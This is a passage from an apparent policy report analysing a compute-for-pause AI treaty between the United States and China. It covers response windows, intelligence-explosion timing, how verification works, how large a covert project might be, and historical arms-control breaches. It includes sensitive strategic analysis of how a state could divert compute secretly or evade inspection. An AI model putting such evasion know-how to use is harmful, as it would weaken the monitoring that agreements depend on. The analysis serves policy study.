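|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
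| The leader would get 60% of control in a race, and the same share in a pause | 2.9 |
| Both states do the same, verified, safety research | 25.5 |

Halving the cost of monitoring effectively protects the whole 36-month pause, because after month 31.8 the follower could not catch up before the leader's scheduled restart. The pause is less stable when the leader has a larger share of control, because the follower then gains less from cooperating and more from a successful breakout. Shared safety research helps because it makes the pause safer and so more valuable to both.

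### What a delivery of chips does to the window

Extra chips speed up the follower's research by the same amount whether it builds them over time or receives them all at once. Quadrupling its compute doubles its research speed, as a year of growth does. A delivery at signing that quadrupled its compute would therefore cut the initial window from 12 months to 8.61.

In the earlier chip-sale example, the follower's compute rose from 10 units to 50. Under Gan's assumptions, a fivefold increase equals almost 14 months of growth. The window would start at about 8.1 months, and the pause could hold only until about month 5. A delivery that multiplied the follower's compute by nine would make the pause unsustainable from the first day. Gan does not report these cases, but they follow from the paper's equations if diffusion and everything else in the main case stay the same.

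In all but the last row below, the paper's own cases with closer compute raise the follower's own research and lower diffusion at the same time, so that the follower starts at the same overall speed.

| Follower's own research, relative to the leader's | Initial progress from diffusion | Window at the start | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 81% | 12.0 months | 18.9 |
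| 27% | 61% | 9.1 months | 8.0 |
| 42% | 41% | 7.6 months | 2.5 |
| 71% | 0% | 6.0 months | Never |
| 100% (equal compute) | 0% | 4.4 months | Never |

The 4.4 months in the last row is for a follower that has as much research capacity as the leader but learns nothing from the leader. Transferring only chips would not stop that learning, or diffusion. With equal capacity and diffusion, Gan's equation gives about 3.7 months, so such a follower could catch up slightly faster than the published figure suggests.

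With a window of 4.4 months, deterring a breach takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main case. Halving the cost of monitoring would lower the critical window to 3.45 months, which would allow an agreement to begin. But the agreement would last only about five months before compute growth shortened the window below that length.

The first row may also be too favourable to a US-China deal. In that row, the follower's own research is as slow as if it had 1.7% of the leader's compute. Anthropic estimates that tighter controls would leave the United States with 11 times China's compute, which means China would have about 9% as much as the United States. If Chinese researchers used their chips as productively as American researchers do, their own research would run at about 30% of the American pace. That is between the second and third rows, where the pause can hold for between two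 and a half and eight months.

Under an equal ceiling, the two states have the same capability, so a secret advance puts the cheat ahead at once and the window as defined so far is zero. Gan instead asks how far ahead a state must get before its lead is decisive. If the equivalent of six months' full-speed progress is enough, no pause can hold at the standard monitoring cost. If it takes 12 months' progress, a pause can hold until month 12.4. An equal ceiling best addresses Beijing's complaint about permanent second place, but it is safe only if a short lead would not be decisive.

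### How far to trust the dates

Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration, and month 18.9 depends heavily on them. With the much higher risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario, the pause can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. It can't hold earlier because the leader would fear a race too much to restart development. With a lower, 25% risk that unpaused development ends in catastrophe, the states gain so little from cooperation that it fails after month 0.1. Cheaper monitoring would extend that to month 5.3. The dates are too sensitive to these assumptions to guide how long a treaty should last.

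The assumption about compute growth is easier to check. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Our World in Data reports that the compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, or doubled every 5.7 months. Both doubling times are close to Gan's six months, but neither measures a country's total installed chips, and China's total may grow at a different rate. A pause could also slow construction, since companies build data centres partly to train frontier models.

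In the main case, a follower that advances secretly throughout a 36-month pause still reaches the final milestone second, even if it overtakes the leader for a time. The response window therefore matters only if a temporary lead can be decisive.

More chips could change that result. By the same equations, a follower that tripled its compute at signing would reach the final milestone at about the same time as the leader. With five times its original compute, it would reach that milestone in about month 35.7, just before the leader was due to restart. Its own research would run at only 29% of the leader's pace, but it would have had a head start of almost three years. This assumes that the leader noticed nothing during that time. Still, the result makes even a moderate chip sale look riskier than the 29% figure alone would suggest.

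### A race after years of stockpiling

The time to respond also depends on how fast AI improves once the race resumes. Plan A would pause most software progress from about 2030 while compute kept growing. In Forethought's essay on "dry tinder", Tom Davidson estimates how much the added compute would speed up an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software and the improved systems then improve it even faster.

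Plan A's compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year from 2030 to 2033. This adds 3 × 0.7 = 2.1 orders of magnitude, or roughly a hundredfold increase. Growth continues at 0.7 for one more year, then slows to about 0.2 a year for the six years to 2040. This adds another 0.7 + 1.2 = 1.9 orders of magnitude, or roughly another hundredfold. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An intelligence explosion would therefore be about 25 times (5²) faster in 2033 than in 2030, and about 600 times (5⁴ = 625) faster in 2040.

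The estimate depends heavily on that factor of five. Under Gan's square-root rule, a tenfold increase makes research only about 3.2 times faster. The table applies both rules to an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030.

| | 2033 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute relative to 2030 | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| Speed-up at 5 times per tenfold increase | 25 times | 625 times |
| Length of the explosion | 15 days | 14 hours |
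| Speed-up under the square-root rule | 10 times | 100 times |
| Length of the explosion | 5 weeks | Under 4 days |

Even the slower rule leaves governments very little time in 2040. Davidson warns that the explosion might already be over if detection took several days, or if there were a delay in destroying the other side's data centres. These periods are much shorter than Gan's windows, partly because Gan measures the time a follower needs to reach the paused leader, while Davidson's figures are for the advance beyond that point.

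The stockpile would also help the follower more than the leader. According to Forethought, the American share of world compute falls under Plan A from 80% before the deal to 35% in 2040, while China's rises from 8% to 20%. If total compute grew 10,000-fold, American compute would grow about 4,400-fold and China's 25,000-fold. If each tenfold increase in compute makes a race five times faster, a race on American chips alone would run about 350 times faster than it could have before the deal, and one on Chinese chips alone about 1,200 times faster.

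How much this matters depends on what would have happened without the deal. Davidson points out that if an intelligence explosion was almost certain to kill everyone anyway, speeding it up does little extra harm. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion altogether, the stockpile could create a new danger.

In Gan's model, the window would stop shrinking if chip production stopped as well and compute no longer grew. Davidson leans towards freezing hardware at first and letting software advance slowly, partly because governments could add chips later much more easily than they could destroy them. But software leaks to covert projects more easily than hardware does. A hardware freeze would also remove what makes a compute-for-pause deal attractive to the follower, unless the follower first received a fixed delivery of chips.

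### Whether compute is the right thing to measure

Chips would be a poor guide to the response window if a follower could catch up mainly through better algorithms, and some recent evidence suggests this is possible. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A Chinese news report, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), says that Sam McCandlish, who co-founded Anthropic with Kaplan, attributed much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms, not only more compute.

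That is not much hardware by the standards of current chip sales. An H200 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. Washington cleared each approved Chinese company to buy 75,000 H200s, which at that rate could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 39 days. The highest estimate that Our World in Data lists for any model is 9.4 × 10²⁶, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Outside estimates can be badly wrong, and McCandlish, according to IT之家, thinks those for Claude have generally been too high. But if this one is even roughly right, the compute behind leading models differs by a factor of nine or more.

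backslashN (2026) concludes in the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* that this is bad news for agreements that rely on counting compute. Plan A would publish algorithms on the assumption that inspectors monitor every cluster large enough to use them dangerously, but clusters smaller than the monitored ones may already be large enough. A commenter notes in reply that Anthropic's statement covers most of its models, so the most capable ones may have needed more compute. The concern still seems reasonable because the compute needed for any given capability keeps falling.

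Ho and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that continued for two years, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take less than 3 × 10²⁴. A pause that stopped all frontier research should slow this down. One that limited only the size of training runs might not, since laboratories could use the time to find better training methods. Lorica (2026) says in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic has raised this problem. Laboratories could then apply those methods as soon as the pause ended. Gan doesn't account for this backlog of unused methods, which would make the real window shorter than calculated.

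However, better algorithms themselves depend on compute for experiments. According to IT之家, McCandlish still considers compute an important foundation of AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Five times the research compute then makes software progress about 2.1 times faster, close to the 2.2 that Gan's square root implies.

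A follower that received chips might also get more out of algorithms it already had, because some methods help little in small training runs and a great deal in large ones. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers, in which a method improves efficiency 1.1-fold at 10²⁰ operations and fourfold at 10²⁵. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) concludes that hardware controls are unlikely to stop advances that need little compute but can substantially affect those that need a lot, which are often the most important.

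A leader that wants more time to respond may gain more at first from protecting algorithms than from restricting chips. In Gan's main case, halving diffusion adds 2.9 months to the follower's catch-up time. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter adds only 1.5 months and, under the square-root rule, requires taking away 44% of its compute. Restricting chips becomes more important as the pause continues. If the follower began a secret advance after two years, its own research would supply almost half of its initial progress, up from 19% at the start of the pause.

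A treaty could also limit what models can do, regardless of the chips and algorithms used to produce them. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes tracking pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. It suggests that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on loss, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Such a limit would reflect improvements in pretraining algorithms, which a count of chips would not.

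A limit on loss, however, would miss gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and carry out tasks. Lorica reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. A follower that stayed within the limit could still use new chips for reinforcement learning.

The pace of progress can also change abruptly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Negotiators who had estimated their response time from the earlier trend would have greatly overestimated how long they had.

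## What verification can and cannot prevent

In a compute-for-pause deal, verification can expose a covert breach, ideally while the other side still has time to respond, and can give early notice that a state is preparing to leave. If a state withdraws openly, verification cannot take back the chips it has already received or the knowledge it has gained.

Even perfect inspection would therefore not by itself prevent the follower from catching up and then leaving. It could help if early notice let the leader restart sooner, which would lower the follower's chance of winning. In the earlier worked example, a drop from 50% to 45% is enough to make the follower stay.

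Inspectors might notice a follower reassembling its training teams or building more capacity than its declared work needs. A state that restarts openly must either shut the inspectors out or let them watch, so its rival learns of the exit at once. But a follower that obeys every rule until the day it gives notice may give inspectors very little to detect beforehand.

### How an unchecked pause unravels

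Without verification, each government has to guess whether the other is complying. Each therefore puts less trust in the other's promise and takes precautions, such as storing chips. Because these precautions look like preparations to leave, they further reduce the other government's trust and lead it to take more precautions.

In the assurance game described earlier, a state should pause only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do so. Suppose the follower starts out 70% sure that the leader is sincere. It believes that an insincere leader would certainly hedge and that a sincere one would do so half the time. When it sees the leader storing chips, its confidence falls to

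(0.7 × 0.5) / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1) = 54%.

A second, separate sign of the same kind lowers it to 37%, and the follower leaves a pause that the leader may have meant to keep.

The follower may be wrong to assume that sincere states hedge only half the time. A sincere state that distrusts its rival will hedge almost as often as an insincere one, so its rival can learn very little from its precautions. Inspection reduces the guesswork, because a government that can check that the stored chips are switched off knows that nobody is training on them, although it still doesn't know what they are for.

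### When a promise can hold without inspection

States keep some promises that nobody checks, sometimes because breaking them would gain little. Many governments expected little gain from germ weapons when they signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system. States might also keep to an AI limit without inspections if a lead of a few months were useless.

A state may also be able to see what its rival is doing without the rival's help. Between the world wars, for example, governments could see one another's battleships under construction. And each state may prefer restraint whatever its rival does. A government convinced that it would lose control of superintelligence has no reason to build it in secret.

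A pause on frontier AI does not meet these conditions well. A short lead might be decisive, and leaders do not agree on how dangerous their own systems would be. Satellites can show a data centre and its power supply, but Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that outside observation cannot reliably reveal what the chips inside are computing. The state that owns the data centre has to cooperate for others to find that out.

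### Why states refuse inspectors

States seldom agree to inspections, even though inspections could reassure both sides. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this is because an inspection that reveals compliance may also expose a state to attack, a problem the paper calls the transparency–security trade-off.

In their model, one state might arm in secret and the other monitors it. The monitoring state offers a reward for restraint and withdraws it if it discovers cheating. Leaving out discounting and the cost of arming, a deal can deter cheating only if

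[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G.

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that monitors detect an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two states save by avoiding an arms race or war, and G is how much better off the cheat is if it succeeds than if it is punished. The left-hand side is the largest reward the cheat could lose, multiplied by the chance of losing it.

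As an illustration, if λ is 10%, S is 2 and G is 10, monitors need at least a 44% chance of detecting the effort. If λ rises to 15%, they need 71%. Chips would let the follower advance faster and probably gain more from a breach, so a compute-for-pause deal needs better monitoring than a plain freeze.

A state can raise τ by admitting inspectors, but the inspectors must not learn so much that their own government would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. The two sides can find a level of inspection that satisfies both if each extra degree of access reveals few other secrets, but not if it reveals many.

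Coe and Vaynman show that without the trade-off, the states can always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a state that cheats leaves both sides in the same military position they would have been in without an agreement. This result does not carry over to a compute-for-pause deal, because a follower that leaves with the leader's chips is stronger than it would have been without the deal. Even perfect, harmless inspection might therefore not be enough.

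Iraq is the clearest of their cases. It had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and inspectors wanted to search the palaces where he lived. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. American officials took his refusals as evidence that he was hiding weapons.

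Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships through the Washington and London treaties without inspections. The ships took years to build, and spies and newspapers could follow the work. The powers could not agree on armies or air forces, because factories that made civilian aircraft could quickly switch to bombers and only inspectors could have told the difference. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had fallen, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

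During the Cold War, an attempt to freeze missile numbers failed in 1964. Satellites later let each superpower count the other's missile silos, and the SALT I talks succeeded. Verifying limits on smaller, mobile missiles required inspectors on the ground. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then decided it could not accept them itself. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 instead gave inspectors more limited access. At one factory they used a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others.

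Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in these cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but nobody knows how much of that spending the trade-off caused. The British memoranda and Iraqi recordings are good evidence that officials feared exposure. The claim that the Iraq War would not have happened without the trade-off is much less certain, because Washington also wanted Saddam gone.

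### The same trade-off in data centres

A large data centre is hard to hide because it takes months to build and draws a great deal of electricity. But it is hard to tell what the centre is being used for, since the same chips can serve customers one day and train a forbidden model the next.

An inspector who could see everything the chips did would also see model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), training methods, customers' data and perhaps intelligence work. In most arms control, secrets exposed by inspections help an enemy plan an attack, but in AI they can also help a rival catch up. An American laboratory that opened its code to Chinese inspectors might lose its lead as a result. The trailing state fears instead that inspections could reveal how few chips it has and where they are.

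Private companies own most AI data centres, which makes them easier to inspect than weapons factories. Harack and colleagues advise governments to preserve this advantage by not putting AI facilities next to advanced military equipment. They also look for a device that, like the missile sensor, reveals only the answer to an agreed question.

### What inspectors could check, and how soon

Most proposals focus on chips, which are easier to count than algorithms. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, so inspectors could track most of them from a single manufacturer.

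The table below draws on that brief, work by Harack and colleagues, Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), and Cankaya's working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*.

| What inspectors would check | Method | Maturity | Time to deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number and location of declared chips | Site visits, cameras and supply records | Usable now | At once, if states grant access |
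| What staff are working on | Interviews and protection for whistleblowers | Usable now, but unreliable alone | Fairly quickly |
| Whether declared chips could join a large training run | Limits on data flowing between groups of chips | Needs small changes to existing equipment | No firm estimate |
| What a data centre has computed | Records of network traffic, checked later by sampling | Parts exist, but the whole system is unproven | Months, on optimistic estimates |
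| Results of agreed tests on a private model | Secure computing features in some current chips | Partly available, but not safe against every state | Soon for basic versions |
| Rules or claims built into the chip itself | New security hardware | Mostly at the design stage | Two years to several, if it works at all |

Checking network traffic is the method most like the missile sensor. Devices on a data centre's cables turn everything that enters or leaves into hashes, which are short strings that change if the data changes. The other state receives the hashes, while the operator keeps the data. Later, the other state picks some hashes at random, and the operator must supply the original data to a secure facility. The facility checks that the data matches the hashes, repeats the computation and reports only whether the computation followed the rules. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026)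 proposes recording the traffic on every cable between a cluster and the outside world in this way, with a gateway designed to stop unrecorded information from leaving.

Checking a random sample of records keeps the cost down. If one record in 1,000 comes from forbidden work, a sample of 1,000 has a 63% chance of including at least one such record, and a sample of 5,000 has a 99% chance. Cankaya wants the monitoring equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. But sampling works only at sites where this equipment is installed, so inspectors still need other ways to find undeclared chips.

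The published timetables differ, probably because they describe different stages of the work. Harack and colleagues think that developers could build and install monitoring devices outside the chip in as little as several months. Cankaya sets a goal of weeks or months, but for a system that nobody has yet built in full. Scher and Thiergart say that most of the methods they review need years of research first. Engineers may well be able to build a first device in months, but two rival governments would each need longer to be confident that it resists attack by the other.

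Experts disagree most about security hardware in the chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Governments cannot inspect the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so they would struggle to rule out a hidden weakness in a rival's design.

Harack and colleagues rate kinds of agreement as well as methods. They think a transfer of AI chips could be verified today, provided the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse, but that verifying rules about what data centres compute would first take five years of serious effort. A compute-for-pause deal combines the two, so the follower could confirm immediately that the chips had arrived, while the leader might wait years for a reliable way to confirm that nobody was using them for forbidden training.

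Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors who can enter data centres, count chips and watch them continuously could do much of what better devices would later do remotely. But this access would revive the fear of exposure at the start of the deal, when trust would be lowest.

Governments could shorten the wait by starting work on verification before they agree on a pause. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Such preparation would be easier to agree on than a pause, although Kratsios's warning against global governance suggests that even this might meet resistance in Washington.

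### How large a covert project might be

The AI Futures Project estimates that, despite these checks, a competent Chinese covert project prepared for a year before the deal could divert about 0.5% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. That figure is the median, and the 80% range is 0.1% to 1.4%. The group thinks an American project could be about as large, but has studied that case less closely.

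One of the group's members estimates a risk of around 20% that, in the first ten years, a covert project overtakes the deal or comes close enough to force the other parties to react. Both figures are judgments. No government has run an agreement like this, and either side might decide not to attempt a serious covert project.

If the United States has 80% of the world's compute, as Plan A assumes for the period before the deal, a covert project with 0.5% has 1/160 of American compute. By Gan's square-root rule, its research runs at about 8% of the leader's full speed. It would need roughly six years to match six months of the leader's progress, if its compute stayed the same and it learned nothing from outside. A covert project is therefore most dangerous if the pause is long, or if research leaks or, as Plan A intends, is published.

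Growth in lawful compute also makes the inspectors' task harder. To rule out a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips, they have to account for 99% of all chips if the world has 10 million, and 99.9% if it has 100 million. A deal that allows rapid construction therefore needs more accurate accounting each year to give the same assurance.

The member who gives the 20% figure thinks a breakdown of the deal is the greater danger overall, based on a co-author's estimate that the chance of one is about 50% over the same ten years. Better inspection should reduce the 20% more than the 50%, since many breakdowns would happen in the open.

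### Which agreement leaves a first defector the smaller lead

Chips could also enforce the rules, not just record what happens. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, examine a proposed security processor that would sit beside each AI chip in a tamper-resistant case. It could prove to outsiders what the chip had done, or block forbidden computations. To reassure rivals, each bloc might supply its own processor, and the chip would work only if both processors allowed it.

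An agreement could use these processors only for verification. Every state would then be physically able to break the rules, but the others would soon know and could respond in kind. Alternatively, the processors could enforce a shared set of rules that nobody could change alone. Aarne and Petrie think verification would probably be more stable. Under enforcement, a state that secretly found a way around the rules could race while its rival's chips still prevented the rival from doing the same. Under verification, the rival could restart as soon as it detected the breach, so the first defector would gain a smaller lead.

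They support this with a simple model. Keeping the agreement is worth 1, winning a race is worth U, and both losing and catastrophe are worth 0. If p is the risk of catastrophe and w is the first defector's chance of winning, a state stays when

U × (1 − p) × w < 1.

With U at 1.5 and p at 10%, a state stays as long as w is below 74%. If winning is worth 2, the limit falls to 56%, and a catastrophe risk of one third brings it back up to 75%. Above a certain risk, no chance of winning is high enough to make a state leave. (The paper prints that level as 1/U, but its own inequality gives 1 − 1/U.)

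Aarne and Petrie think a defector would struggle to reach the 74% limit if detection is fast. Their conclusion depends heavily on U, as they acknowledge, and on treating defeat as no better than catastrophe. In the report's earlier worked example, the follower values winning at 2.5 times the pause and losing safely at half the pause. With p at 30%, the limit is only 46%. A follower at parity already has a 50% chance of winning, so it leaves even if the other side notices immediately.

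The argument also concerns covert breach more than open exit. A state that openly leaves a verification agreement can turn all its chips to frontier training the same day. If its chips enforce the rules, it has to defeat the protection or make new chips, which could take years. Chip-enforced rules might be worse against a secret breach but better against catch-up and exit, because they would keep the transferred compute from becoming useful for a race, much as a remote shut-off would. They would not affect any knowledge the follower had gained. The leader would also need a way to release its own chips, since a departing follower could refuse to approve any change to the rules.

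Aarne and Petrie wrote in April 2025 that enforced rules would be more stable if a very short breach could be decisive, perhaps within hours, but they did not find this plausible. Forethought later estimated that in a race after years of stockpiling, an intelligence explosion in 2040 would last between 14 hours and four days, which is much closer to that case. If those estimates are even roughly right, verification alone becomes less suitable the longer a pause lasts while compute grows.

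### From detection to response

Detecting a breach helps only if someone acts on it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually "loath to call out and seriously act upon opponents' non-compliance" because it wants to protect the agreement. A president who had spent years defending a pause could easily hesitate in the same way.

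A leader's reluctance to restart after a breach weakens deterrence as much as poor monitoring does. With Gan's payoffs, a 32% chance of timely detection is enough to deter cheating, provided the leader always restarts when it finds a breach. If the leader would restart only half the time, the chance of detection has to be 64%. If it would restart less than about a third of the time, even perfect detection doesn't deter cheating.

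A government also has reasons to be careful about how it responds to an alarm. If inspectors check 1,000 data centres every month, and their equipment raises a false alarm once in every 1,000 checks, they will have about 12 false alarms a year. If the leading state restarted its AI programme after each one, it would soon destroy the deal. But if it dismissed them all, a cheat that was caught could easily claim that the alarm was false.

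Cankaya therefore wants the parties to agree in advance on steps for investigating an alarm, with more disclosure at each step until they know whether a fault or a violation caused it. Aarne and Petrie similarly suggest that a state caught in a violation could accept more intrusive inspections for a time to rebuild trust. But a state with military secrets at the same site might refuse to reveal more even if it had broken no rule, as Iraq did.

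## What past arms agreements show

No state has traded an AI pause for chips, but states that were behind have accepted limits on weapons, and several of them later cheated or left. In each case it matters which state was behind, whether the agreement helped it catch up, whether anyone checked compliance, how the agreement ended, and whether the state meant to leave from the start. Original intent is usually the hardest of these to determine, because governments rarely have just one reason for quitting.

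### Japan and the naval treaties

In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty. It limited their total tonnage of battleships and battlecruisers in the ratio 5:5:3:1.67:1.67, with 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 315,000 for Japan. It also named the ships each navy had to scrap. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* cites this list as a precedent in its proposal for a ban on superintelligence.

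Japan had asked for 70% of the American tonnage and got 60%. Its planners believed that a fleet attacking across the Pacific had to be about 50% larger than the defending fleet to win. At 70%, the American fleet would have been 43% larger than Japan's, and at 60% it was 67% larger. American codebreakers had read the message that allowed Japan's delegates to settle for 60%, so Washington held out for that figure. In return, the United States and Britain promised to build no new fortifications at most of their bases in the western Pacific.

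The treaty probably helped Japan catch up, mainly by holding the leader back. Japan was spending almost a third of its government budget on the navy in 1921, and the United States could easily have outbuilt it. After the treaty, Congress paid for few new ships while Japan built closer to its limits. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 extended the limits to smaller warships and allowed Japan about 70% of the American tonnage in those classes, though only 60% in heavy cruisers. By December 1941, Japan's navy had roughly 70% of the total tonnage of the American navy.

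As Coe and Vaynman describe, nobody inspected the fleets. Japan used the lack of inspections partly to prepare for the end of the limits. It built the Mogami class of cruisers with 6.1-inch guns, as the London treaty required, but designed the ships to take 8-inch guns, which it fitted after the treaties had ended. It also built support ships that its yards could quickly convert into aircraft carriers.

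Any party could end the Washington treaty on 31 December 1936 if it gave two years' notice. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, after the other powers had resisted its demand for parity. Its navy had already begun planning the battleship Yamato, which at 64,000 tons was almost twice the treaty's limit for a single ship. Japan started building the Yamato on 4 November 1937, eight days after the United States started a new battleship, the North Carolina. The United States finished its ship eight months before Japan finished the Yamato.

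So the leader did have time to respond, and it had far more industry. In July 1940 Congress approved an expansion of the fleet by about 70%. Japanese naval planners expected the ratio of their fleet to the American fleet to fall from 70% to about 30% by 1944. This gave them a reason to fight early, although the American oil embargo was a more immediate cause of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

Japan does not seem to have planned to leave the treaty when it signed in 1922. The navy minister who led its delegation, Kato Tomosaburo, thought his country could not afford an arms race with the United States. Other officers opposed the treaty from the beginning, and they gained control of the navy in the early 1930s, when a new minister forced many of the treaty's supporters to retire. This resembles the earlier example in which a government signs in good faith and its successor leaves. But those officers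 had also wanted to leave when Japan was weaker, so its improved position explains only part of the decision.

### Germany after 1919

The Allies forced the Treaty of Versailles on Germany in June 1919 by threatening to resume the war. The treaty cut the German army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, submarines and military aircraft. It was the main reason Germany was behind, and it did not help Germany catch up.

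Allied inspectors worked in Germany until January 1927 and destroyed a great deal of equipment, but they could not see what Germany was doing abroad. From 1925 it secretly trained pilots at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union, and it later ran a tank school near Kazan. In March 1935 Adolf Hitler revealed that Germany had an air force and announced conscription for an army of 36 divisions, or about 550,000 men. Hitler had always meant to break the Treaty of Versailles, and earlier governments had already evaded it.

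In April 1935, Britain, France and Italy condemned Germany's announced rearmament but did nothing to reverse it. Their combined forces were still much stronger than Germany's, but they lacked the will to act. The state leading in AI faces the same danger if it hesitates to restart its programme after another state leaves the pause.

Britain signed a separate naval agreement with Germany on 18 June 1935. It allowed Germany a fleet with 35% of British tonnage, or roughly 420,000 tons. Germany could have 45% of Britain's submarine tonnage at first and could raise this to 100% later. The British government reasoned that a cap was better than unlimited building, which it could no longer prevent. A leader gives up least by making a deal in this situation, because the follower would probably catch up anyway.

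Germany cheated on the size of individual ships, declaring the battleship Bismarck at 35,000 tons when it was really about 41,700. But German shipyards were too slow for the overall limit to matter much. When the war began in September 1939, Germany's surface fleet was still far below 35% of Britain's, and it had only 57 submarines.

The agreement had no withdrawal clause, and its text described it as permanent. Hitler renounced it anyway on 28 April 1939, arguing that Britain's guarantee to Poland had destroyed the agreement's basis. Three months earlier he had approved a fleet plan that would eventually have broken the limit. Germany therefore left so that it could catch up, rather than after catching up.

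The National Institute for Public Policy compares China's incentives in AI arms control with Germany's under the Treaty of Versailles. The comparison is a reasonable warning about cheating but weak evidence about compute-for-pause deals, because a state that accepts limits in return for something it wants has more to lose by leaving than Germany did.

### The nuclear test moratorium

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958, without a treaty or inspections. The Soviet Union was behind, with about 80 tests to America's 190 or so. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower announced that the United States no longer considered itself bound, but promised to give notice before it tested again. France, which had not joined, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

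On 30 August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it tested a bomb two days later. It carried out almost 60 tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history, of around 50 megatons. Such a series takes months to prepare. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had told his weapons scientists of the decision in July, while talks on a permanent ban continued in Geneva.

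The United States tested underground on 15 September 1961, two weeks after the Soviet Union resumed testing, but did not test in the atmosphere until 25 April 1962. This is probably the best historical example of a short response window. The United States, then the leader, saw the Soviet exit immediately but took almost eight months to respond in kind because it had let its preparations lapse.

It is less clear whether the pause helped the Soviet Union catch up. Neither side tested, but laboratories on both sides kept designing weapons, so each had a backlog of ideas to try when the pause ended. The side that chose the end date could have its tests ready. An AI pause could leave a similar backlog of untested training methods, and a state planning to leave could have its experts and computers ready for a date only it knew.

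The Soviet Union was far behind the United States in long-range missiles when it left the pause in 1961, with only a handful of its own. Khrushchev was also in the middle of a crisis over Berlin and under pressure from his own military. There is little sign that he agreed to the pause in 1958 only to break it, since he had campaigned for a test ban for years and had halted Soviet tests on his own earlier that year.

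President Kennedy said in March 1962 that the United States would never again offer a moratorium without inspections. Washington and Moscow then tried to agree on a comprehensive ban. By early 1963, according to *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), their disagreement had come down to how many inspections each side would allow on its territory each year. Moscow offered three and Washington wanted seven.

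In August 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union settled for a treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, a ban each could monitor from outside the other's territory. To win over the Senate, Kennedy promised to keep the United States ready to resume atmospheric testing at short notice. The treaty is still in force, so the Soviet exit from the testing moratorium in 1961 did not make later agreement impossible, but it did lead the United States, which was ahead, to insist on better terms.

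### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 and destroyed its stocks. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans them, opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. The Soviet Union helped write it and was one of the three governments that kept its official records.

Over the same years, the Soviet Union greatly expanded its secret biological weapons programme. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories disguised as a civilian drug industry. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Soviet scientists had been behind in molecular biology, and the agreement clearly helped their country overtake the United States in biological weapons, which the United States had stopped developing.

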